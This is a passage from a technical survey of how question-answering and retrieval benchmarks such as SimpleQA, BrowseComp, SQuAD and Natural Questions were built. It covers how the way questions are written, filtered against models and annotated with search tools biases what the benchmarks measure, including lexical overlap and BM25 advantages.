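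In one of the researchers' own examples, a question about the film *The Guns of Navarone* describes a wartime campaign as "an attempt by the Allied forces to capture islands in the Aegean Sea". The evidence passage describes it as "an attempt by Allied forces to capture the Italian-held Dodecanese islands", also in the Aegean Sea. The wording is too close to be a coincidence, and the quiz writer had most likely read the same article or a text copied from it. The researchers collected the evidence after the questions were written, so they did not show the writer a passage, but the writer could already have found it. How often this happened is unknown.

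### The case for trivia questions

*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) gives the most thorough defence of questions written by people who know the answers. It argues that a benchmark with a leaderboard is already a trivia tournament, because someone writes questions, contestants answer them, and the organisers declare a winner. Quiz organisers have decades of practice at making such contests fair, and most dataset builders have ignored that experience.

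The writer of a good quiz question needs to know the subject to make sure the question has only one answer. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger contrast such questions with a query in Natural Questions about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The reference answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won. A system that answers 1998, when the women's team won, gets no credit, although the query doesn't specify men's hockey or ice hockey. Systems therefore score higher on the benchmark when they happen to make the same assumptions as its annotators.

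In Quizbowl, a competition for school and university teams, writers add some details that look like hints in order to exclude wrong answers that a knowledgeable player might defend. In one question about the television doctor Gregory House, the writer specifies that he is "not Sherlock Holmes" before mentioning that his address is 221B.

Quiz writers also try to separate strong players from weak ones. A question that everyone or nobody answers correctly does not help rank them. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated how large a test set must be to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. In one comparison, 2,500 questions were enough if all of them could separate the systems, but 15,000 were needed if three-quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly annotated. They also cite an analysis by Ellen Voorhees, which found that the TREC 2002 test set could not reliably separate systems less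 than seven points apart.

TriviaQA gets only part of this benefit. Quizbowl moderators read the most obscure clue first and players may interrupt, so the player who needs fewer clues wins. The extra clues therefore measure how much each player knows. TriviaQA gives a system every clue at once, so the extra clues mostly make the question easier. As Boyd-Graber and Börschinger acknowledge, TriviaQA's writers were knowledgeable, but they did not arrange their clues from most to least obscure. Its questions also come from 14 websites, with no common editor to apply Quizbowl's standards.

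Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that trivia questions are "fake" because the asker already knows the answer, but reply that the same is true of a final exam. The comparison is apt, but an exam is useful because there is reason to think its results carry over to other work. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger don't make that case for trivia, and they say that the trivia community does not understand what real users need. Clear questions make a ranking more precise, but it may still measure the wrong ability. A system that finds Brigham Young from three clues may fail when a user supplies only one, and more trivia questions will not reveal that failure.

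Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's argument is stronger against leaving questions ambiguous. Natural Questions keeps the ambiguity of real queries, but NQ-open scores each one as if its annotators had found the only acceptable reading, so it doesn't measure how well a system handles ambiguity either. If real applications have to handle unclear questions, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger want the task to include that, for instance by rewarding a system that recognises two readings and asks which one the user meant.

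### SimpleQA: clear questions that models get wrong

By 2020, several dataset builders had gone beyond ordinary knowledge-testing questions and deliberately favoured examples that were especially hard for models, as Clark and colleagues observed. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, combines this preference for hard examples with the quiz writer's concern for a single clear answer. Its 4,326 short questions are intended for language models answering from memory.

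For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators wrote each question together with its answer and a link to a supporting page. Each question had to specify the kind of answer expected, so "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" had to be narrowed to which city or which company. The answer could not change over time and had to be available by the end of 2023. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites.

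The resulting questions are clear but not much like what most people ask. The answer to one is the full name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. About a third of the answers are dates and another 15% are numbers, while only about 4% of TriviaQA's answers are numerical expressions.

The rules did reduce ambiguity. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 finished SimpleQA questions to a third annotator and examined the disagreements. They found real faults in 2.8% of the questions, such as asking for the distance between cities without specifying by road or by air. The AmbigQA workers found several answers for more than half of the NQ-open questions they examined. The checks differ because AmbigQA's workers searched for every plausible answer, while SimpleQA's third annotator only had to give one. Still, the gap is large enough to support the claim that people who know the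 answer can write less ambiguous questions.

Difficulty came from a filter. While writing, annotators saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. Suppose that each response is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The question then survives with probability

$$1-p^4$$

A question that the models answer correctly 90% of the time has a 34% chance of passing the filter, and one they answer correctly half the time has a 94% chance. The filter therefore removes most easy questions and almost no hard ones, so GPT-4o's 38% score in 2024 does not estimate how often it was right about short factual questions in general. Wei and colleagues checked whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the filter, answered 29% correctly and declined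 to answer 35%, so the difficulty was not limited to OpenAI's models.

### What an audit of SimpleQA found

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google reviewed SimpleQA and kept 1,000 of its questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. They found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and smaller clusters about Indian vehicle registration codes and *South Park* episodes. They suspect that annotators' incentives led to these clusters. An annotator who has found one question that passes all the checks can produce more by changing the name of the town.

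Haas and colleagues made some cuts for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, they removed 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restricted AI companies' use of their sites. Their check for conflicting sources began with 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12%) as ambiguous or because sources disagreed. This is about four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated, but the two figures describe different samples. In earlier steps, when Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, they preferred to keep questions that leading models got wrong. A correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so this preference also tends to keep questions with bad labels. The 12% therefore probably overstates the error rate of the full set. Filtering questions against models carries this risk in general.

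Haas and colleagues then applied one more filter of this kind. After cleaning, 1,073 questions remained, on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4. They discarded 73 that all the leading models answered correctly, and its score fell to 55.6 although neither the model nor any remaining question had changed. (The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those the model attempted.)

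That 55.6 was the highest result in September 2025, followed by 52.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 51.9 for its o3. The makers of these models have since released stronger ones. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as web search, performance was nearly perfect. This fits the way the questions were written, with specific names and dates that often lead a search engine straight to the right page. SimpleQA Verified therefore measures how well a model answers from memory, and Haas and colleagues recommend it only for that purpose.

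Filtering can skew a set of questions even when they start from users' interests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of models' memory built from questions that reflect the interests of many users, but it keeps only those that models still found challenging. This filter makes the difficulty of the questions atypical, even if their topics may be typical of what people ask.

### BrowseComp: clues that are hard to search for

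BrowseComp, another OpenAI benchmark, tests agents that search the web over many steps. Its 1,266 questions also start from a known fact. As *LakeQA* (2026) describes it, writers added conditions until only one answer fitted. They then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that existing models, including OpenAI's own research agent, failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) also works backward from known facts to write questions in Chinese.

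*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) gives an example of a question that asks for a short-lived 1990s television series. Its clues are that one actor was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. Someone trying to remember a programme might describe it indirectly, but would be unlikely to remember what an actor's father did for a living but forget the actor's name.

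The Brigham Young question has three clues, any of which would probably be enough to identify the answer. In the television question, each clue fits many people, and only the combination identifies the series. The question's only names are Tennessee and the Caribbean, so a retriever has few rare words to match. Because each writer knew the answer, the quiz writer could choose informative clues, and the BrowseComp writer could choose true clues that do little to narrow the search on their own.

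*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on 830 BrowseComp questions, whose writers had tried to make the answers hard to find. Each full question was used as a search query over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. BM25 placed 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, while the best dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, placed 14.5% there. The gap narrows when agents write their own, shorter queries, but GPT-5 still answered only 55.9% of questions correctly with BM25, compared with 70.1% with the dense retriever. So a writer who knows the answer doesn't necessarily produce a question that favours BM25; the effect depends on whether the writer uses that knowledge to help or hinder the searcher.

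In reverse writing, the writer can easily check that the intended answer meets every condition, but showing that nothing else does would require examining every other candidate. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, human annotators tried to verify 1,005 of the questions against documents, and 830 passed. Most of the others failed because the annotators could not find enough evidence with reasonable effort, so the answers to those questions were not necessarily wrong. *FineVerify* (2026) reports 10 faulty questions even among 200 of the 830 that passed, some with inconsistent evidence and some with more than one valid answer. Its reviewers inspected only the cases that a program had flagged, so the true number may be higher.

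Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. In August 2025, Allabadi and colleagues tested three systems, one from Anthropic, one from Google and one open-source, on 60 of its questions, and all scored zero. In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compared 11 newer models on BrowseComp, all with the same search tools. Their scores ranged from 51.4% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 77.3% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 72.1%.

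Some of that success does not come from searching. With all tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. That is a generous measure, but the same paper gives a plausible account of how memory helps agents with tools. More than half of their searches started from an idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. This works well on a question with many conditions, because an agent can guess a series and then check the guess against the actors' biographies. A vague question from a real user gives the agent much less to check a guess against.

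*LiveBrowseComp* tries to stop models from answering from memory by using 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth. Human searchers solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of the new questions, so the new answers are probably no harder to find. But the writers still started from facts they knew and added conditions. One question, about a piece of software, identifies the World Health Organization as an agency "whose acronym doubles as an English interrogative pronoun". Using recent facts prevents models from relying on memory, but it does not make the questions resemble those of people who want to know the answer.

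## What happens when the question is written from a given passage?

Quiz writers add facts that a user would not have, but they mostly choose their own words. SQuAD's question writers could see the passage containing the answer as they wrote, so they could also borrow its wording. Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD to test reading comprehension, where borrowed wording matters less because the system is given the same passage. It became a bigger problem when later researchers withheld the passages and made systems search for them.

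### How workers wrote SQuAD's questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly selected 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on links between pages. They removed images, figures and tables and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs.

Next, they hired workers in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A worker saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it. At the pay rate of $9 an hour, someone who wrote all five spent about 48 seconds on each question and earned about 12 cents for it. That time included reading the paragraph, thinking of a question, typing it and highlighting the shortest stretch of text that answered it. The highlighted text became the reference answer.

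To discourage copying, the researchers showed workers examples of good and bad questions, displayed a reminder with every paragraph to avoid its words and phrases, and disabled copy and paste on the paragraph text. For the development and test questions, other workers then marked at least two more answers per question. This guards against badly marked answers but not against copied wording, which makes the answer easier for those workers to find.

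### Why workers still copied

One SQuAD question is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The sentence with the answer reads "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." The worker replaced "Students" with "Who" and "thronged" with "went", and kept the other six words in order.

Rajpurkar and colleagues did not test why workers copied, but their set-up suggests several reasons. The answer had to be a stretch of the paragraph, and the fastest way to ask for one is to turn the sentence around it into a question. Names have no synonyms, so a worker who avoided both "Luther" and "Wittenberg" would have had to write something vaguer or much longer. Words in view also come to mind first, an effect that Clark and colleagues tried to avoid in TyDi QA by hiding the answer text. Disabling copy and paste does little to prevent this, since retyping six words takes a few seconds. The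 workers were paid by time, and Rajpurkar and colleagues describe no program that checked how much of the wording came from the paragraph.

SQuAD's workers often rephrased the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions and found that 64% differed in grammatical structure from the sentence containing the answer. In 33%, the question was linked to that sentence mainly by a synonym, and in 9% the link required outside knowledge. The figures for TriviaQA were 69%, 41% and 17%. SQuAD's questions therefore differed from their evidence in structure nearly as often as TriviaQA's did, but they replaced words less often. At least 58% of the SQuAD questions needed neither a synonym nor outside knowledge.

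### Two measures of lexical overlap

The simplest measure is the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, write it as

$$\frac{|Q\cap C|}{|Q|}$$

where $Q$ is the set of words in the question and $C$ the set of words in the passage (the context). They count every word, including "the" and "to", because even these can help a system find the answer.

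The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller set instead:

$$\frac{|Q\cap C|}{\min(|Q|,|C|)}$$

A question is nearly always shorter than its passage, so in practice both formulas divide by the length of the question. The results differ because researchers count different words. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) reduce words to their dictionary form and ignore names, question words and function words such as "the". They call an overlap high if the coefficient is above 0.85, low if it is 0.4 or less, and medium in between.

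The Wittenberg question has seven different words, and the answer sentence contains five of them ("to", "Wittenberg", "hear", "Luther" and "speak"), so the simple share is 0.71. The coefficient uses only "go", "hear" and "speak". The sentence contains two of these, which gives 0.67, a medium overlap. The coefficient better measures avoidable copying, because a writer often can't replace a name. The simple share is closer to the overlap that affects a search, because names are often the rarest words in a question.

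### How much SQuAD questions overlap with their passages

In *Learning to Ask*, Du, Shao and Cardie (2017) compared about 90% of SQuAD's questions with the sentence that contained the answer, and found an overlap of more than 50% for most pairs. They describe overlap as the number of shared content words divided by the number of all words in the question. Few questions could exceed 50% on that measure, because words like "what", "did" and "the" take up much of a short question, so the percentage probably refers to content words only. They also found that 6.67% of the pairs had no content words in common, but they attribute most of these to errors in the recorded position of the answer, which made their program pick the wrong sentence. The share of questions that avoid the sentence's vocabulary is therefore lower than 6.67%.

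*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) compares SQuAD questions with the whole passage, using OneStopQA as a baseline. OneStopQA is also a reading comprehension dataset, and its passages and questions are similar in length to SQuAD's, but its questions require more inference.

| Share of the question found in the passage | SQuAD | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
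| Single words | 53% | 46% |
| Content words | 49% | 38% |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 20% | 12% |

Much of the single-word overlap seems hard to avoid, because any question about a text has to mention its subject. The relative difference is largest for word pairs, which are a better sign of copied phrases. People wrote both sets of questions for given passages, so the table doesn't show how far the overlap would fall if the writers had never seen the text. The comparison with TyDi QA gives a better idea, since the questions had four times as many shared words when their writers had seen the text.

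Questions with little overlap are also too few to affect a system's total score much. Those with a share of up to 0.3 make up only about 5% of Shinoda and colleagues' development set and 7% of their test set. The percentages can be calculated from the scores they report for one system on these questions, on the rest, and overall.

### What copied words do to a BM25 score

Suppose the Wittenberg sentence is a passage of average length in a large collection, and BM25 gives its words the invented weights below. Common words such as "who" and "to" have zero weight in this example. With $k_1 = 0.9$ as before, a word that occurs once in the passage contributes its weight divided by 1.9.

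| Word | Weight | Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak? | Who attended the reformer's lectures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg | 9 | 4.7 | – |
| Luther | 7 | 3.7 | – |
| hear | 4 | 2.1 | – |
| speak | 4 | 2.1 | – |
| **BM25 score** | | **12.6** | **0** |

Both questions ask for the same fact, but the worker's question scores 12.6 and the reworded one scores 0, which would give BM25 no basis for retrieving the passage.

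Most people would at least mention Luther. For "Who attended Luther's lectures?", the right passage scores 3.7, but so does every other passage of the same length that matches only on one mention of Luther. If "lectures" has a weight of 5, a passage about the timetable of Luther's lectures scores 6.3 and ranks above the right one. For the worker's question, a passage about Luther's house in Wittenberg scores 8.4 for the two names, and the right passage scores 4.2 points more because it also matches "hear" and "speak". Its lead therefore depends on two ordinary verbs that a writer could easily have replaced.

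Dense retrievers also benefit from words shared by the question and passage, although their formula does not count them. *Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering* (2022) tested several learned retrievers on Natural Questions and found that all of them were more likely to return a passage with the answer when it contained more of the question's words. BM25 depends more heavily on this overlap. *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval* (2022) compared six datasets and found that BM25 generally did better where the overlap was larger, while dense retrievers outperformed BM25 where it was small.

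### Do readers rely on shared words?

The reader can also use copied words as a shortcut. It can find the sentence most similar to the question and pick a phrase of the right type from it, without using the sentence's meaning.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured how often the passage sentence that shares the most content words with a question also contains the answer. The rate was 76.3% in SQuAD. It was 46.3% in NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a summary of a news article, and 20.5% in a checked sample of TriviaQA.

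Part of the difference comes from passage length. A SQuAD passage has 5.2 sentences on average, so a sentence picked at random has roughly a 19% chance of containing the answer. Passages in NewsQA and TriviaQA have about 30 sentences, so the chance is about 3%. Compared with chance, the best-matching sentence is a stronger clue in NewsQA than in SQuAD. SQuAD's high percentage therefore shows that the shortcut works well there, but not that copying is the only reason.

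Sugawara and colleagues also tested BiDAF, a well-known neural reader of the time. It gave exactly the right answer to 71.4% of the questions whose answer was in the best-matching sentence and to 56.6% of the others. When they deleted everything except that sentence, its score on the first group rose slightly, to 73.3%. That group made up 76.3% of the questions, so BiDAF could answer about 56% of SQuAD from one sentence per passage.

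Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) got a similar figure in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*. They trained a reader on only the sentences that best matched the questions, measured by the similarity of learned vectors instead of shared words, and it answered 51.9% of SQuAD questions. But the same method answered 51.0% of questions in a version of Natural Questions that supplies a passage, even though nobody wrote those questions from a passage. So the fact that a question can be answered from one similar sentence doesn't prove that its writer copied from the passage.

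SQuAD is less vulnerable than Natural Questions to other shortcuts. A reader that saw the passage but not the question found the answer to 38.5% of Natural Questions and only 8.8% of SQuAD, probably because SQuAD has several questions per paragraph, so a reader can't guess the answer by picking the most prominent name or date. When the passage is supplied, SQuAD therefore tests a reader's ability to use the question more than Natural Questions does, even though its questions copy words from the passage.

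### Sentences added as distractors

If a reader relies on matching words, a sentence that resembles the question without answering it should mislead the reader. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built such sentences for 1,000 SQuAD questions. One of these was "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", with the answer "Prague". Their method has four steps:

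1. A program changes the meaning of the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
2. It picks a false answer of the same type, such as "Chicago".
3. It combines the two into a statement.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

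The result, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", goes at the end of the paragraph. The right answer is still Prague.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published reader models. With the version of the added sentence that harmed each model most, the average token F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Choosing the worst version for each model exaggerates the damage somewhat, but the average still fell to 46.6 with one version chosen at random. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a randomly chosen added sentence.

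The errors fit the word-matching explanation. The researchers examined four of the readers in detail. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the reader had picked a phrase from that sentence 96.6% of the time. Copied phrases in the question offered some protection. One of the four readers combined several trained copies of BiDAF. Among the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. A question like the one about Wittenberg matches the sentence containing its answer so closely that an added sentence can hardly match it better.

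Jia and Liang also lowered the readers' scores without deliberately reusing words from the question. They searched for the strings of common English words that most lowered each reader's performance. Adding these strings cut the four readers' average score from 75.7 to 46.1.

Training BiDAF on distractors helped mainly against similar distractors. Its score on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when the researchers put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers.

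### Larger readers depend on overlap less

By 2021, researchers were using stronger readers based on BERT, a Google language model trained on large amounts of text. Shinoda and colleagues compared how two sizes of BERT scored on SQuAD questions with high and low overlap. On their development set, the gap was about eight points for both sizes, but on their test set it was only 2.3 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. Both sets come from SQuAD, so the size of the gap evidently depends a lot on the particular questions. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) also found that answerable SQuAD questions tended to be harder when they were less similar to the passage.

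A weakness of such comparisons is that questions with little overlap may be harder for other reasons, for example because workers who bothered to rephrase also asked about more difficult points. To address this, Bandel and colleagues selected low-overlap questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes questions the paragraph does not answer. Annotators reworded each question to have high overlap without changing its meaning, while a program checked the overlap and highlighted the matching words. The resulting dataset, ALSQA, has 365 questions, a little over half of them answerable.

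One ALSQA passage describes the borders of southern California. "What borders with the state of Nevada?" has an answer in it, the Mojave Desert. "What is at the south border with Arizona?" does not, because the passage puts the Arizona border to the east, but "south", "border" and "Arizona" all occur in the text. A system that treats shared words as a sign of an answer will get the first question right and the second one wrong. Bandel and colleagues therefore subtract a model's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from its accuracy on the answerable ones. They tested ELECTRA, another language model from Google, which had to decide whether each question was answerable:

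| Model | Passes through the training data | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 90.8% | 53.7% | 37.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 90.5% | 54.6% | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 89.5% | 71.4% | 18.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 91.1% | 72.3% | 18.8 |

The larger model halved the difference, entirely because it did better on the unanswerable questions. Longer training changed the difference by about one point, well within the margin of error for so few questions. The paper's title mentions longer training because it had a big effect on other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Bandel and colleagues add that the larger ELECTRA did much worse halfway through its first pass through the training data, so training may help early on and then stop helping. The difference probably isn't due to overlap alone, since a model that calls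 too many questions answerable would show the same pattern.

The language models of 2025 and 2026 are far larger than ELECTRA, so they plausibly depend much less on shared words when reading a passage. But two sizes of one model are weak evidence for that prediction. Shared words would also still matter for search, because even a better reader cannot use a passage that the retriever missed when the question was worded differently.

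### Programs trained on SQuAD copy more than people

Researchers also used SQuAD to train programs that write questions. Du and colleagues built an early neural one that turned a sentence into a question. Their best version scored 12.28 on BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words a text shares with a human-written reference. A baseline that copied the longest clause of the input sentence, without turning it into a question, scored 11.20. Copying came this close because SQuAD's human-written questions reuse so many phrases from the source sentences.

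A score like this and training on the same questions both reward copying. Du and colleagues also added an explicit copying step, which replaced any placeholder the system produced for a word outside its vocabulary with the input word that the network had weighted most heavily at that point. Rare words, which matter most to BM25, could therefore pass unchanged from the sentence into the question.

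Shinoda and colleagues found that four later question generators all produced questions with more overlap than the SQuAD questions they were trained on. In one example, the passage contains the words "the iPod has also been accepted as a business device". A SQuAD worker asked "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", with an overlap of 0.29. A generator given the same passage and answer produced "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?", with an overlap of 0.64.

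Adding generated questions to a reader's training data can make it rely more on matching words. With questions from one generator, the smaller BERT improved from 80.7% to 81.7% on high-overlap development questions but dropped from 72.3% to 70.5% on low-overlap ones. The results were inconsistent, however, and the same reader improved slightly on low-overlap test questions.

Shinoda and colleagues used a dictionary of synonyms to replace the words that SQuAD's training questions share with their passages. The method is crude and turned "How many documents remain classified?" into "How many text file remain classified?" It still raised the smaller BERT's score on low-overlap test questions from 70.9% to 73.6% and hardly changed its overall score. There are only about 800 low-overlap questions, so this gain could partly be chance. The larger BERT gained half a point on them and lost 1.4 points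 on the rest.

### Test questions written by language models

Many benchmark builders now have a language model write questions from given passages. Like a SQuAD worker, the model has the passage and the answer available when it writes each question, but it can produce tens of thousands of questions at low cost.

*FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) is a search benchmark of 55,352 queries on patents for chemical mixtures such as coatings and cosmetics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was given three related passages and wrote queries that only one of them answered. A smaller model then checked that each query was realistic and specific enough to pick out the right passage from the three. Chemists later agreed with the intended passage in 93% of their judgements. These checks confirm that a query fits its passage, but a query that copies the passage's wording passes them more easily.

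Systems had to find the right passage among about a million, most of them on similar subjects. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 0.375. The best general-purpose dense retriever scored 0.232, and four commercial ones scored below 0.01. The only dense retriever to beat BM25 scored 0.409 after training on the benchmark's own queries. Venugopal and colleagues note that BM25's strong result is unsurprising because the queries were generated from the passages.

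In another version of the test, the wrong passages came from randomly chosen patents, and BM25's score rose to 0.467. Venugopal and colleagues explain that passages on similar subjects share the queries' vocabulary, which weakens the signal BM25 relies on. They trace the commercial retrievers' poor results, which shared vocabulary does not explain, to passages on similar subjects having nearly identical vectors.

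The problem can persist even when the passage is hidden from a language model, because the model may already know the answer from its training. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) compared search queries from eight language models with queries people wrote for the same 100 situations. One situation describes a friend who is worried about health after a trip to Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". One model's query mentioned prion disease and "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms that someone in this situation would probably learn only from the search results.

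Ma and colleagues found that 7.4% of the specific ideas in the models' queries were prominent in the relevant documents but appeared in neither the description of the situation nor any human query. This probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, because two of the five kinds of prompt deliberately included material from the documents, and human checkers confirmed only about two-thirds of a sample. Telling the models to avoid such ideas reduced them but did not eliminate them. Generating many queries and keeping only those without detected problems removed 99%.

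Machine-written queries can also differ from human ones in style. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) reports that when a language model wrote queries for scientific papers entirely by itself, they contained more conditions than human queries and were too specific and formal. Giving the model examples of human queries made its queries much more realistic.

Instructions to avoid a source's wording work better for names and dates than for everyday vocabulary. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) used a language model to generate indirect queries for training a retriever, and told it to avoid the source's names and rare words. Only 1.7% to 6.4% of names and dates still appeared in the queries, depending on the task. But on one of the four tasks, the generated queries shared considerably more everyday vocabulary with their sources than the test queries did, which had been made harder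 by hand.

### Filters against copied wording

Builders can also measure the overlap and reject questions that copy too much. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, did this for questions that a language model had written about 200 Wikipedia articles. They rejected a question if it shared four consecutive words with its evidence, or if its ROUGE-L score against the evidence was above 0.35. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, not necessarily next to each other. If that series has $L$ words, the question $m$ and the evidence $n$, the score is

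$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The language model then paraphrased each surviving question, and the paraphrase had to pass the same filter. Of 2,306 generated questions, 1,945 survived, and the researchers chose a balanced set of 951 from these.

Both rules catch copied phrases better than copied words. The earlier question could be reworded as "In Wittenberg, who came to hear what Luther would speak about?" This version shares no four consecutive words with the original sentence, but it contains all four words that counted in the BM25 example, so it still scores 12.6. ROUGE-L would catch it if the evidence were that one sentence. If the evidence were a 60-word paragraph, the 11-word question could not score above 0.31 even if it copied every word in order, because the formula also divides by the length of the evidence. A filter that added up the weights of the shared rare words would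 guard more directly against an advantage for BM25.

Kuehlkamp and colleagues checked the outcome with BM25, which ranked a right passage first for 36.3% of the filtered questions. They take this as proof that the filters worked. The same figure was 22.7% for questions that human readers had asked about scientific papers. But that collection has 1,585 papers instead of 200 articles, so BM25 had many more wrong passages to choose from. That could explain the gap even if the machine-written questions copied no wording from their passages. A test on human questions about the same 200 articles would show how much the wording of the machine-written questions still helps BM25 find the right passage.

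## How do search tools shape the answers that annotators record?

Annotators who look up answers to other people's questions start from the results that a search engine or another program shows them. They can reject those results but cannot record an answer from a page they never see.

### One query's path into Natural Questions

Every query in Natural Questions had a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results. If there were several, Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked one. For the query "name the substance used to make the filament of bulb", the page they kept was the article on incandescent light bulbs.

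On that page, an annotator looked for the first paragraph, table or list that contained everything needed to infer the answer, and marked it as the long answer. The short answer within it was presumably "tungsten". About 50 annotators did this work, averaging 80 seconds per question. They marked a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short answer (or a plain yes or no) for 36%.

Nobody searched beyond the one page, and this affects the benchmark in three ways. One is that questions vanish when Google handles them badly. Suppose users' queries, after the filters on length and form, follow a distribution $p_b(q)$, and a share $b$ of them have a Wikipedia page in the top five results. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the resulting collection of questions $q$ and pages $d$ as

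$$p(q,d)=\begin{cases}p_b(q)/b & \text{if } d \text{ is the top Wikipedia page for } q \text{ and is in the top five}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The remaining queries keep their relative frequencies. The excluded queries have probability zero, so a larger sample would not include them either. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not report the value of $b$.

Annotators also miss answers on pages they aren't shown. If the answer is on the second-ranked page, the annotator correctly marks the first page as having none. This is harmless in the original task, where recognising a page without an answer is part of the test, but NQ-open drops the question. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) cites an analysis of TyDi QA that suggests how common this could be. In that analysis, Asai and Choi (2021) found that between 50% and 74% of the questions marked unanswerable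 were retrieval misses, meaning the search had supplied an article without the answer.

For the questions that NQ-open keeps, an annotator's short answer $s$ depends on the page $d$ as well as the question $q$, so it is a sample from $p(s\mid q,d)$. NQ-open then deletes $d$ and uses the answer from that one page to grade systems that search all of Wikipedia. Such a system might find an article on Edison's early lamps and answer the filament question with "carbon". This is correct for those lamps but would not match a reference answer taken from the article on modern bulbs.

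The quality checks on Natural Questions could not detect any of this. Four experts reviewed a sample of 139 recorded answers and found 90% of the long answers and 84% of the short ones acceptable. These percentages measure whether the recorded answers are right, not whether others are missing. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also had 25 people annotate each question in the sample, but all 25 saw the same page for a given question. They marked seven different passages on the page for the filament question.

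### How many questions vanish?

MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of Bing queries, includes the queries that annotators could not answer, so it is possible to measure how many are lost when the retrieved passages contain no answer. Annotators saw each query with about ten passages retrieved by a single system, wrote an answer if they could, and marked the passages it came from. The unanswered queries could not be used to test search systems, which excluded 38% of the training queries and 45% of the development queries.

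In *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) read 150 of the discarded queries and the passages the annotators had seen for them. Only four queries were ill-formed. In 20 cases the annotator had overlooked a passage with a full answer, and in the other 126 the passages answered the question only in part or not at all.

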